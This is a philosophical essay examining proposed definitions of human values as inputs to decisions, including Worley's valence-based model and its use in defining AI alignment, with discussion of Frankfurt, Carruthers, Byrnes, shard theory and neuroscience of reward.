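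The filter excludes the driver's belief. It also excludes the digits, because the student's knowledge of her social security number is a belief and the digits' influence on her bid isn't a goal. It excludes tiredness because that isn't a goal either. But after reading the digits, the student is willing to pay $56 for a keyboard, and that willingness has the direction of fit of a desire. The filter therefore admits an arbitrary valuation even though it excludes the arbitrary number that produced it.

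It fails on the craving, which is clearly a desire. The craving subsides when he smokes a cigarette, but not when he sees that he isn't smoking.

The accountant's conviction is harder to classify. She isn't disposed to give, so by Stalnaker's definition she doesn't desire to. Her conviction also behaves like a belief in some ways, since a good argument that aid does no good might change her mind. Treating it as a hybrid with both directions of fit, as some philosophers treat moral convictions, wouldn't help, because a hybrid would have to move her to give and her conviction doesn't.

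Beliefs and values also mix in less dramatic cases. Elliott and Korf describe scientists who disagree about whether very low doses of some chemicals can harm people in ways that the effects of larger doses wouldn't predict. Both sides' assumptions are about how the world is, so the filter discards them. Yet a scientist may have accepted the possibility of harm because she cares about public health. Her concern then influences her decisions through that belief, so discarding the belief would hide part of the concern's influence.

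### Endorsement

Counting the craving as a value seems wrong because the smoker is against it. Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 paper on free will, described an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. The addict wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than his own will has moved him. David Lewis put this idea simply in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989): to value something is to desire to desire it. The smoker desires cigarettes without desiring to desire them, so the craving isn't a value by this definition.

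The filter also works for the accountant. She wishes she wanted to give as strongly as she wants a new kitchen, so on Lewis's formula she values giving. It works for the digits too, because a student who learned that they had tripled her bid would presumably not want them to affect it. But many students may have thought their bids sensible, and a student who doesn't know how her valuation arose may endorse it. The filter therefore needs a standard for how much she must know.

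If endorsement is the only condition, the driver's belief about the bridge wrongly counts as a value, because she wants her beliefs about roads to guide her driving and so endorses its influence on her decision. Lewis applied his formula to desires, which in effect filters inputs by direction of fit before testing for endorsement. Applying the two conditions in that order gives the expected result in all four cases.

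In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account on the grounds that a desire about a desire is still a desire. It adds another competing desire to the smoker's conflict, and it isn't clear why this one should represent what he really wants when the craving doesn't. Appealing to a desire about that desire would raise the same question again.

Watson instead distinguished two systems. A person's motivational system is whatever moves him to act. His valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with his factual beliefs, yield his judgement of the best thing to do. Watson's example is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player places no value on doing this, not even a small value that his other values outweigh.

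The two systems are easy to write in the notation for the decision process. If $m$ is the agent's motivations, $v$ her values, and $b$, $o$ and $s$ her beliefs, options and state, then

$$d = G(m, b, o, s) \qquad\qquad j = J(v, b, o, s)$$

where $d$ is what she does and $j$ is what she judges best. For the accountant, $j$ is giving and $d$ is keeping the money. Watson's values are inputs too, but to a process that produces judgements. The input definition treats $m$ as if it were $v$, which does no harm as long as people do what they think best. When they don't, someone trying to help has to decide which of the two to serve.

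The endorsement criterion also has counterexamples. Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a desire for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Lewis's formula, without further conditions, implies that he values the drug. Frankfurt avoided this result by requiring that the person want the desire to move him to act.

Jonathan Bennett's 1974 essay on Huckleberry Finn raises a more serious difficulty. Out of sympathy, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, though he believes this is wrong and that he ought to turn Jim in. His considered judgement agrees with the slave owners, and he would count his sympathy as a weakness. An endorsement filter would include the slave owners' morality among his values and exclude his concern for his friend. Many readers would do the opposite. If they are right, a person can be mistaken about which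 of his inputs are his values, and a desire can be one of his values even if he rejects it.

The filter also limits which agents can have values. Dogs and small children don't have desires about their desires, so perhaps they have likes but no values. But Worley wanted a structure that could model arbitrary values, and this one applies only to agents that can reflect on their own desires.

### Criteria for choosing

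One could define values as the criteria a person uses to make a choice, such as morning light or a short walk to work when choosing a flat. Thomas Kuhn did so for science in 1977, as Elliott and Korf recount. He listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standard criteria for judging theories. He called them values rather than rules because they influence a choice without determining it. Two scientists who share all five can still choose different theories, since one may give more weight to simplicity, or they may disagree about how simple each theory is.

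Worley wrote that values determine decisions. Kuhn's view contradicts this only if it means that values settle a decision by themselves. On a weaker reading, values only have to make a difference to the decision, and Kuhn's criteria do make a difference to which theory a scientist chooses. Much of the remaining conflict disappears if a person's values include the weights she gives them, as ValuePilot's six numbers do, because then two scientists with different weights don't share all their values.

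However, his contrast between values and rules has an odd consequence. Elliott and Korf report that Heather Douglas doubts whether internal consistency should count as a value, because acceptable science must always have it. By the same reasoning, honesty isn't a value for a witness who would never lie, and becomes one only when she starts weighing it against her convenience.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman apply a similar idea to AI in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about difficult decisions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks them to reflect on the options. The interviews produce "values cards", and participants then say which of two cards is wiser in a given context. These comparisons form a "moral graph" that could guide an AI system. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025)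 describes the values in this work as "constitutive attentional policies", meaning what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. "Constitutive" excludes things someone attends to only as a means to something else.

That qualification excludes whether the bridge is open, which the driver pays attention to only because she wants to get home. It should also exclude the digits. Ariely and colleagues made every student consider a price based on the digits of her social security number, so the digits would count as a value if attention were the only criterion, but no student was trying to find a keyboard that matched them.

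Attention is a poor guide to whether the craving counts as a value. At eleven at night the smoker can think of little except cigarettes, and he isn't thinking of them as a means to anything else. To exclude the craving, one has to deny that buying the packet was a meaningful choice. The only apparent reason to deny this is that he was acting against what he cares about. That reasoning is circular, because the filter was supposed to identify what he cares about.

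The accountant's conviction passes if she thinks about people in poverty whenever she plans her spending, even if she then keeps the money, because helping them is among her criteria. It doesn't pass if the subject occurs to her only at dinner. *Full-Stack Alignment* presents filtering out ideological slogans as an advantage of this approach, and her conviction may be such a slogan. Some people who never act on a principle are indeed only repeating it. But the filter also excludes the honesty of a witness who never thinks of lying, since she doesn't pay attention to honesty either.

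The cards also may not record inputs to participants' earlier decisions. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered criteria they had been using all along, or they may have worked some out during the conversation. Their satisfaction fits both accounts, and relying on it also reintroduces endorsement as a criterion for what counts as a value.

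### Stability across situations

Psychologists usually expect a value to persist across situations. Elliott and Korf quote a classic definition that goes back to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes values as concepts or beliefs about desirable end states or behaviours that "transcend specific situations", guide how people select and evaluate things, and are ordered by importance. Schwartz's theory of basic values groups them into ten broad kinds, including security, achievement and benevolence. Someone who values security might save money, lock her door and avoid motorcycles.

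A test of stability alone correctly excludes the driver's belief, which will be useless once the bridge reopens. But she has other beliefs that affect her decisions everywhere, such as that heavy things fall and that strangers may lie. The test would wrongly count most general knowledge as values.

Arbitrary numbers like the digits can have a stable effect on the prices people give. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents, then had them all price tones of various lengths nine times. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, and the gap didn't close over the nine rounds. In another experiment, with three different sounds and a new suggested price before each, the first price had more influence than the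 latest one.

Ariely and colleagues attribute this to people having no exact price in mind at first, so that their first decision becomes a precedent for later ones. An accident can therefore produce a lasting input, though a narrow one. In a version of the experiment that used the first three digits of people's social security numbers as the suggested price, participants also ranked the tone against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The digits had no detectable effect on the ranking. Whether the stability requirement rules out such a precedent depends on how different the situations that a value must cover are.

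The smoker's craving easily meets the stability requirement, since it may last through several jobs and two marriages. The accountant's conviction, which she has held since she was a student, meets it too. Schwartz's full definition can still exclude the craving, but only because the smoker doesn't believe that smoking is desirable. Requiring values to transcend situations also excludes a liking for cake that appears only in cafés, even though Worley's loose description of values included tastes.

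### Learned influences

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, a 2022 account of how people come to have values, defines a value as a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. For example, when a small child drinks some juice, her brain's reward system strengthens the computations that had just led her to it. After enough repetitions, the sight of juice triggers those computations, and she reaches for the cup. A shard is a set of such computations with a shared history of reinforcement.

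This is close to the input definition, but adds a requirement about where the input came from. It fits the liking for cake well, and could explain why someone picks cake after dinner and fruit after a run. Different contexts activate different shards, so the person doesn't need a single ranking that holds in every context.

The driver's belief is also learned, and a particular context (driving home) activates it. Shard theory excludes it by separating shards from the world model, the agent's store of information about how things are, which shards use to get what they steer towards. In effect, this is the direction-of-fit distinction again. The digits pose a similar problem. Nothing rewarded the student for having a high number, so the number isn't a shard. But she did acquire the precedent that her first bid sets for the next one, and similar choices activate it. If she acquired it through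 reward, it counts as a shard, and the experiments don't show whether she did.

Nicotine reinforces smoking very directly, so shard theory counts the smoker's craving as one of his values. It also counts his wish to quit, which currently has less influence on what he does. One can accept this and say that people have values they would rather not have. The friend deciding whether to offer him a cigarette would then need some other way to tell which of his values to respect.

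Shard theory describes the accountant better than most alternatives do. Praise from her friends may have reinforced her talk about poverty, so that dinner activates it but her banking app doesn't. But this description fits equally well the colleague who wants to look generous. If she cares about the poor and he doesn't, they must differ in something other than the contexts that activate their behavior.

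### What each filter adds

The input definition was attractive because it identified values by what they do. The filters keep to this in varying degrees:

| Filter | Bridge | Digits | Craving | Conviction | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of fit | Out | Out, but the bid they produce is in | In | Out | How the input responds to evidence |
| Endorsement | In, unless direction of fit comes first | Out | Out | In | What the agent thinks of the input |
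| Criteria for choosing | Out | Out | Unclear | In only if she thinks of it when choosing | Attention, and a line between ends and means |
| Stability | Out | Unclear | In | In | How widely the input operates |
| Learned influence | Out, with a separate world model | Unclear | In | In, but only for her talk | A history of reinforcement |

The direction-of-fit criterion requires the least change to the definition, which stays functional because how a state responds to evidence is part of what it does. Stability can also be defined functionally, by an input's effects over time. But neither criterion excludes the craving, and under the stability criterion, the conviction counts as a value only if the accountant's talk is enough to make it an input.

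A history of reinforcement isn't part of what an input does now. Suppose someone built an exact copy of a person. The copy would make the same decisions for the same internal reasons, but it would have learned nothing, so on a strict reading of shard theory it would have no values. A defender of the theory could drop the requirement of a history and keep the requirement of contextual influence, but then the digits and the driver's belief would be harder to exclude.

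Endorsement is the only filter that excludes the smoker's craving and includes the accountant's conviction, as expected. Lewis would not have accepted that this filter takes the definition outside functionalism, because he held that desires, including desires about desires, are defined by their causal roles. But it does change which role makes a state a value, so that determining decisions is neither sufficient nor necessary. The smoker's craving affects his decisions as Worley's definition requires, but it isn't a value because he doesn't endorse it. The accountant does endorse her conviction, which makes it a value even though it has no effect on what she does with her money.

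Elliott and Korf warn against this kind of definition more generally. They distinguish what values are from what values can do, because one kind of value can play several roles and different kinds can play the same role. For example, a belief about what is desirable may cause a decision, justify it, or both. They recommend using whichever of their four concepts suits the task.

Worley's project involves at least two tasks, which need different lists of inputs. A system that predicts what a student will bid for a keyboard should include her digits if they affect her bid. A system that shops for people should ignore the digits, and it shouldn't buy the smoker cigarettes just because it can predict he would buy them. The unfiltered definition suits prediction, but Worley wanted to know what people care about. His best guess was that the relevant inputs are valence, which would sort inputs by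 the kind of brain signal they are.

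## Valence as the proposed input

If a person's values are valence signals (how good or bad things feel to her), neuroscientists could look for them in her brain without asking which inputs to her decisions she endorses or attends to. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* gives three reasons to prefer this approach: valence is observable in theory, it correlates with what people value, and the problems it leaves open are neuroscientific rather than philosophical.

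### Control systems and prediction error

Worley proposed that the brain is, or can at least be usefully modelled as, a hierarchy of control systems that work like thermostats. He took the idea from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and works to reduce its errors. Each control system has a set point, which Worley describes as a prediction of its input. The system sends a positive signal up the hierarchy when the input moves towards the prediction, a negative signal when the error grows, and a neutral signal when it has too little information to tell.

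On this theory, "good" and "bad" are names for how the signals feel as they travel upwards. Desire is the feeling of noticing a large error and acting to reduce it. Mixed feelings occur when some control systems send positive signals and others send negative ones. Familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, and people whose behaviour is hard to predict seem creepy. Worley admitted that such explanations risk being just-so stories.

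Worley had two main reasons for believing the theory. One was simplicity, since comparing an input with a set point is about the simplest thing a control system can do with it. The other was that the theory matched his experience of meditation and the claim in Buddhist psychology that a positive, negative or neutral feeling accompanies every sensation. A commenter accepted the claim about experience but doubted that it supported the theory. People can't report most of what their neural circuits do, so a meditator who finds a feeling attached to every sensation hasn't observed the underlying control systems. Worley agreed, and said he was betting on what better brain imaging would find.

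### Predictions chosen to fit

The same commenter's more basic objection was that people often seek out surprise. They like varied food, and music that keeps breaking the patterns it sets up. Programmers who train AI agents by reinforcement learning often add a reward for reaching unpredictable states, because it makes the agents explore. An agent penalized for prediction error would explore too little, and at the extreme it would sit in a dark room where nothing unexpected happened. If rewarding surprise helps artificial agents learn, evolution may well have done something similar.

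Worley replied that many set points are fixed. A system that always predicts a full stomach keeps producing an error signal in the dark room until the animal eats. To explain exploration, he suggested another control system that tracks how many bad signals the others send and has a set point for that number. When there are too few, it sends bad signals of its own, and the person feels restless. The commenter thought the other systems would overpower this one, since they would all act to prevent the errors it was meant to produce.

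Replies like Worley's are always available, and that is a weakness of the theory. The commenter granted that anyone can represent values as the minimisation of prediction error, at least approximately, by picking the right predictions. The construction is easy to write down. Let $u(x)$ be how much a person likes outcome $x$, let $M$ be the highest score any outcome gets, and suppose her brain "predicts" an outcome worth $M$. Her prediction error is then

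$$e(x) = M - u(x)$$

and whatever makes $u$ largest makes $e$ smallest. This works for any $u$ with a maximum, including that of someone who hates cake or loves surprises. The theory therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies the predictions without looking at what the person goes for.

Calling a set point a prediction also blurs the distinction people need between predicting something and wanting it. Someone who predicts rain on Saturday plans around it, while someone who wants rain for her garden gives more thought to the possibility that it stays dry, and gets the hose out. The commenter suggested that Worley keep the control systems and say only that they minimise some kind of error. Another commenter thought that the brain probably has one system for accurate prediction and many others for things like blood sugar, company and variety.

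Worley moved most of the way to this view. He said it increasingly looked as if he had generic control systems in mind, and he liked to talk about prediction because it made his theory easier to translate into related ones. The weaker theory is more plausible, and for some bodily needs it is testable, because physiologists can measure the level of salt or warmth that a person's body maintains, without asking what the person prefers. It is much less clear what the set point would be for someone who cares about keeping her promises.

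### From signals to a ranking

Worley's formal model doesn't depend on prediction. It needs only a brain that produces valence signals and combines them. Let $X$ be the set of all possible states of the world and let $H(x)$ be state $x$ as a particular person perceives it. Each valence function $\upsilon_i$ stands for one control system and turns the perceived state into a number. An aggregation function $\alpha$ combines these numbers into one:

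$$\pi(x) = \alpha\bigl(\upsilon_1(H(x)),\ \upsilon_2(H(x)),\ \dots,\ \upsilon_n(H(x))\bigr)$$

Worley calls $\pi$ the preference function. The person ranks state $x$ at least as high as state $y$ exactly when $\pi(x) \geq \pi(y)$. This gives the weak ordering of the standard preference model, along with an account of where that ordering comes from.

Suppose that the woman in the café has three relevant control systems. One responds to sweetness, one to how full she is, and one to the company of her aunt, who baked the cake. They send these signals when she eats the cake and when she eats the cookie:

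| Control system | Cake | Cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 5 | 3 |
| Fullness | −3 | −1 |
| Company | 1 | 0 |

If $\alpha$ simply adds the signals, the cake gets 3 and the cookie 2, so she ranks the cake higher. But if $\alpha$ counts negative signals double, the cake gets 5 − 6 + 1 = 0 and the cookie gets 3 − 2 = 1, so she ranks the cookie higher. Worley doesn't say what $\alpha$ is. Even if we measured every valence signal in her brain, we wouldn't know which she ranks higher unless we also knew how her brain combines them. Under the input definition, $\alpha$ looks like part of the decision process, so the valence proposal still leaves the problem of separating the process from its inputs.

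Because the model goes through $H(x)$, $\pi$ gives the same number to any two states of the world that look the same to someone. Suppose a mother's children are safe in one state and in serious danger in another, but she doesn't suspect the danger. The model makes her indifferent between the two states, though she would certainly deny it. Worley considered dropping $H$ and applying the valence functions directly to the world, but the functions describe signals in her brain, which can't respond to a danger that has had no effect on her.

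This matters because Worley used the model to define alignment. If $U$ is the utility function of an AI system, the person and the system are aligned when, for all states $x$ and $y$,

$$\pi(x) \geq \pi(y) \iff U(x) \geq U(y)$$

By this definition, a system aligned with the mother would also have to be indifferent to harm that she never learns about.

Worley himself admitted other limits. One is that the function $\pi$ ranks every possible state of the world against every other, which no brain could do. Even a world that 300 yes-or-no facts describe completely has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. He wasn't sure whether this was a fault. One could answer that a brain only needs to be able to compare any two states, just as a kitchen scale can compare any two things that fit on it without anyone having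 to weigh everything. This answer works less well for people, though, because thinking about an option can change how someone feels about it.

The model also leaves out time. In it, a person evaluates all the states at once, but the world changes while she is working out what she wants, and someone else may take the last slice. The model also does not specify which values would be ideal, or when a person has changed so much that her earlier values are no longer hers. Worley thought these might not be real limits, since persistent or ideal values may not exist.

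### What the signal has to do with value

Worley built on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence represents value. On this account, the unpleasantness of a pain is a kind of perception of badness that doesn't require the concept of badness. Carruthers compared this to an animal seeing that there are about thirty dots on a screen without having the concept of thirty. He was arguing against the hedonic account, which holds that valence is value and doesn't represent anything, so the unpleasantness of a pain is itself what is bad about it.

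*Values, Valence, and Alignment* rejects both Carruthers's account and the hedonic account. Worley thought that Carruthers had the explanation backwards, because he explained valence, a simple signal, in terms of value, which is more complicated. The hedonic account starts with valence but leaves no room for computation between valence and value. In Worley's own constructive account, the brain makes value by adding up valence signals. He called his argument for this account a sketch and made the rest of his model conditional on it.

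The accounts disagree about whether valence can be mistaken. Suppose a virus makes someone vomit after she eats chicken salad, and for weeks afterwards the thought of chicken disgusts her. On Carruthers's account, her disgust misrepresents the chicken as bad. On the hedonic account, there is nothing for the disgust to be wrong about. On Worley's account, one control system may conflict with the others, but there is no value outside their signals that they could all be wrong about.

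Carruthers's later work *On Valence* (2023) answers part of Worley's complaint by proposing that valence represents adaptive value, roughly how much something contributes to survival and reproduction. Natural selection made some things rewarding or punishing from the start, such as food to a hungry animal or damage to its body, and other things become so by association with them. Valence therefore carries information about adaptive value, and Carruthers argues that this explains why brains use it to learn and to choose. A biologist can define adaptive value without mentioning what anyone cares about, so the account no longer explains something simple in terms of something mysterious. But it changes the meaning of "value". A man who gives a kidney to a stranger probably doesn't improve his reproductive prospects, but it would be odd to conclude from this that he has misjudged what he values.

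Another theory, the reflexive imperativism of Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, treats valence as a command. On this theory, a pleasant experience includes the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!". Barlassina defends it against Carruthers's theory in *Beyond good and bad*. Carruthers points out that if imperativism is true and valence underlies all decisions, then everyone always acts to get certain experiences for themselves. The inputs to the mother's decision would concern her own feelings about her children's safety, and the children would matter only as a means.

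Carruthers gives several reasons to reject the command theory. It predicts that valence signals appear near the brain areas that plan movement or keep goals active, but neuroscientists find them mainly elsewhere. It also has trouble explaining why some people can't stop looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror were an instruction to have less of the experience, they would look away, whereas a representation of something bad would naturally attract attention, because bad things are worth knowing about. These are good arguments against a pure command theory, though they depend on a reading of the neuroscience that Carruthers describes as highly simplified.

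Carruthers's view also undermines the use of direction of fit to tell values from beliefs. In *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay about his 2025 book on how people explain actions, he describes a desire as the representation of an outcome with pleasure built into it. Like a belief, this representation can be correct or incorrect. Only the intention that results from a decision and the automatic urge to act that comes with the desire have the function of making the world fit them. If this is right, a test that keeps only inputs with that function would exclude the valence signals that Worley wants to keep.

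Valence signals also depend on beliefs. Carruthers cites experiments in which expecting a wine to taste good made it taste better, and notes that jumping out of an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether you believe your parachute works. So even if an experimenter could find the valence signals and measure them separately, changing someone's beliefs would often change those signals.

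### Valence as a property of thoughts

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives valence an even larger role than Worley does but, unlike Worley, attaches it to thoughts. In Byrnes's *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a valence. For example, someone lying in bed thinks "I'm going to get up". If the valence is positive, the thought stays and she probably gets up, but if it is negative, her brain drops the thought and looks, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new direction.

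In this theory, valence belongs to thoughts about an action rather than to the action itself. Going to the gym appeals to someone when she thinks of it as keeping her New Year's resolution, but not when she thinks of the noise and the smell. Worley's $\pi$ gives each perceived state one number, but if Byrnes is right, the number depends on which aspects she is attending to. There would then be no single ranking of going to the gym against staying at home for the model to capture, only rankings of particular ways of thinking about them.

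Byrnes also denies that valence has anything to do with accurate prediction, since a person's brain can model a future in which she gets up just as well as one in which she doesn't. He traces valence to innate drives, such as circuits that mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. A learning process spreads valence from these experiences to whatever regularly comes before them or brings them to mind. The drives aren't goals, since a goal such as getting out of debt consists of learned concepts, and genes don't encode the concept of debt.

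He says that it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone goes to the dentist despite dreading it, something about the thought must have appealed to her, if only getting it over with. This guarantees that valence is an input to every decision, but it also means that we explain little by saying "she did it because its valence was positive." The theory's empirical claim is that the brain contains one signal that keeps or discards thoughts.

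Despite this, Byrnes's *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* does not define values as valence. To find out someone's values, Byrnes would ask her and write down the answer. He expects her to list things she likes to see in herself, which may have very little influence on what she does. When the accountant who never gives says at dinner that people ought to give a tenth of their income, only the thought of saying so has to win out in her brain. She vividly imagines how the words will sound, while the bank transfer seems remote. This can be true even if she fully means what she says.

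Byrnes adds a condition that separates the accountant from a colleague who makes the same speech to look generous. If someone fails to live up to a professed value without feeling bad, avoiding the question or making excuses, then they never held that value. The accountant feels bad when a charity writes to her, so her conviction has valence even though it doesn't determine what she does with her money.

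Kaj Sotala had made a related proposal in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), a paper about hypothetical AI systems that learn human values and act on them. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying an emotional colouring that varies with context. On this definition, a person's idea of honesty is a value because a good feeling is attached to it. This is closer to ordinary speech than Worley's proposal, since people say they value honesty rather than a signal. It also preserves information that the signals lack. A +3 for honesty and a +3 for cake are the same signal, but someone who wants to help needs to know which of the two it is for.

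### A drug that maximises the signal

Most people say they would refuse a drug that kept their valence as high as it goes for the rest of their lives. A commenter on Worley's model concluded from this that people aren't trying to maximise valence. In the commenter's view, people are the learned behaviour of a system that used valence as its training signal, and that behaviour includes refusing the drug. If they had grown up with the drug, they would probably just want more of it. The commenter counted the refusal as a fully valid human preference and argued that discovering such preferences would require studying what people do, with all the problems that brings.

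The objection is clearly right about the formal model. The valence functions give the number a person's brain generates when she is in a given state. If her ordinary life gets 3 and the drugged life gets 100, the model ranks the drugged life higher. Any AI system aligned with her by Worley's definition must do the same, which would give her reason to keep such a system away from her.

The drug example is less damaging to the idea that valence is an input to decisions. A person offered the drug decides before she feels its effects. She may think of taking it as the end of everything she cares about, and that thought might have a valence of −5 while the thought of declining has a valence of 1. Her decision follows these present valences. Byrnes distinguishes real valence, which determines whether she keeps or discards the current thought, from imagined valence, which is part of what the thought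 is about. She can therefore imagine feeling wonderful on the drug and still find the prospect repellent.

Worley could therefore have defined $\pi$ by how she feels now about each state instead of how she would feel in it. But then the ranking would depend on her upbringing, as the commenter said, and on how someone describes the options to her. It would also change as soon as anyone gave her the drug. Worley instead replied that he hoped observing neurons would require weaker assumptions than observing behaviour from outside. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why the signal a scanner picks up should count as what she values.

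### Whether the brain uses one currency

Worley's $\alpha$ needs signals that can be added, which means that the brain has to measure cake, company and fullness on something like a common scale. Many neuroscientists think that it does. In a typical experiment, people lie in a scanner and choose between snacks, sums of money or other goods, while researchers look for places where brain activity rises and falls with how much each person wants the item. (The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of large groups of neurons.)

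Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, in *The root of all value* (2012), pooled data from 13 such studies and found that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, tracked how much people wanted very different kinds of reward. Bartra, McGuire and Kable, in *The valuation system* (2013), analyzed the locations of brain activity reported in 206 published studies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a deeper structure, rose with subjective value, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as for rewards like food. Other areas, including the anterior insula, responded to both very good and very bad outcomes, which suggests that they register how much something matters rather than whether it is good.

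Damage to the first of these areas also affects choice. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011), Camille and colleagues had people choose between bundles of chocolate bars and juice. People with damage there were more likely than others to make sets of choices that fit no consistent ranking. This is better evidence that the area helps cause decisions than a brain scan is, though few patients have damage in just one place, and their injuries vary.

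Overlapping locations don't show that the brain uses a common scale. The smallest region such a scanner can distinguish contains many neurons, so one group could respond to food and a neighbouring group to money without any of them comparing the two. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv make a more general objection in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). Neurons whose activity correlates with the values that economists infer from choices may be encoding something else that usually accompanies those values, such as attention or a plan to act.

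Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may learn directly what to do. Each time the woman enjoys cake at the café, her tendency to order it there gets stronger, and her brain doesn't have to store a value of 3 for cake. People may also choose by rules of thumb, such as taking whichever option is better on the feature they care about most. Hayden and Niv claim only that the brain doesn't compute values on a common scale by default, and it may sometimes do so. Their argument is theoretical and reinterprets existing findings, and no single experiment decides between the two views. But if they are right, people make many everyday decisions without computing a total valence, and $\pi$ is a pattern that an observer finds in the woman's choices, like the preferences Worley wanted to explain.

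Carruthers has also become more cautious about the common currency. His 2018 paper placed pleasure and displeasure on a single continuum, but he now prefers to speak of a common scale, because largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence and the two don't form one dimension with a midpoint. People can still compare them and trade one off against the other. The lack of a single dimension is a problem for valence functions that each return one positive or negative number, but Worley could repair the model by giving each control system two outputs and combining them with $\alpha$.

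Charlie Steiner, who disagreed with much of the agenda, thought Worley had made a pretty good case for a single currency that the brain uses to rate most decisions and predictions. He still denied that this makes valence the same thing as human values. The evidence on common currencies can't settle that disagreement, because a common scale can be an input to decisions without showing what a person is trying to get. Prices, for example, put everything in a shop on one scale and influence what people buy, but a £30 total doesn't tell you what the shopper came to buy.

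### Wanting without liking

"Valence" also covers both wanting, the pull that something exerts on behaviour, and liking, the pleasure of having it. Neuroscientists such as Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separate the two. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats wouldn't eat unless someone fed them, but when sugar touched their tongues they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as healthy rats.

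In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge showed that wanting can appear before any experience of liking. They taught rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that depleted the sodium in their bodies for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting and had not yet tasted it while short of sodium.

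Their brains must have worked out the lever's appeal on the spot, from what they had learned about it and the current state of their bodies. If their brains had looked up a stored value instead, they would have kept avoiding the lever until they tasted the salt again and liked it. The result supports Worley's picture in one respect, because a control system with a set point for sodium would send a different signal about the same lever once sodium ran low. But it also means that $\pi$ must take the state of the body into account, and that a record of what someone has felt about a thing may be a poor guide to what she will want next.

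The rats in that experiment would probably have liked the salt if they had got it. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge produced wanting for something painful. They used light to activate neurons in rats' central amygdala whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod and shocking themselves, and they also pursued cues associated with the shocks.

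The input definition has different consequences depending on which of the two signals valence is. Byrnes chooses something close to wanting, and says explicitly that it differs from pleasure. Valence in this sense does determine decisions, but the definition then implies that the rats valued the rod. Carruthers identifies valence with pleasure and displeasure, which is nearer to what people mean when they say that something is good for someone. He could say that the rats acted on the automatic urge that he separates from valence, in which case their valence didn't determine what they did. Or he could say that the stimulation made them represent the rod as pleasant when it wasn't. Their valence then did determine what they did, but someone who wanted to look after the rats would have to overrule it.

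## Preferences as patterns in decisions rather than their causes

Whatever the inputs to a decision turn out to be, Worley's account also reverses the usual order of preferences and decisions. On the usual account, the woman in the café takes the cake because she ranks it above cookies. On Worley's, that ranking is only a statistical regularity in her decisions:

$$\text{preference} \rightarrow \text{decision} \qquad\qquad \text{inputs} \rightarrow \text{decisions} \rightarrow \text{preference}$$

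If she has faced the choice twenty times and taken the cake sixteen times, she prefers cake with a probability of 0.8. Worley's main reason for putting decisions before preferences is that all animals make decisions, however little they know about themselves. This shows that an agent can decide without knowing its preferences, but not that it can decide without having any, because a ranking could be stored in its brain and guide its decisions unnoticed.

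Worley's claim that preferences come after decisions also depends on reading "probability" as a frequency in her record so far. On that reading, she had no preference on her first visit. If the probability is instead a tendency, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped, she had the preference before she first walked in. But Worley also speaks of latent preferences, such as a liking for persimmons in someone who has never tasted one, and these can only be tendencies.

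### Behaviourists and mentalists

Until about 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they explained preferences in terms of it. Someone prefers X to Y, on this view, exactly when X gives her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that social scientists should make do with rankings, which made preference the basic notion. Worley's proposal that values are valence partly restores the older view, with brain imaging providing the measurement that Pareto lacked.

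Samuelson defined preference by choice alone. Most economists didn't go that far, but Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar position in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). In "Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics" (2016), Dietrich and List find three claims in it: economists should test their theories only against people's choices, two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent, and a theory should ideally represent choices as the maximisation of something. Like Worley, the economist Ken Binmore holds that preferences describe patterns in choices and don't cause them.

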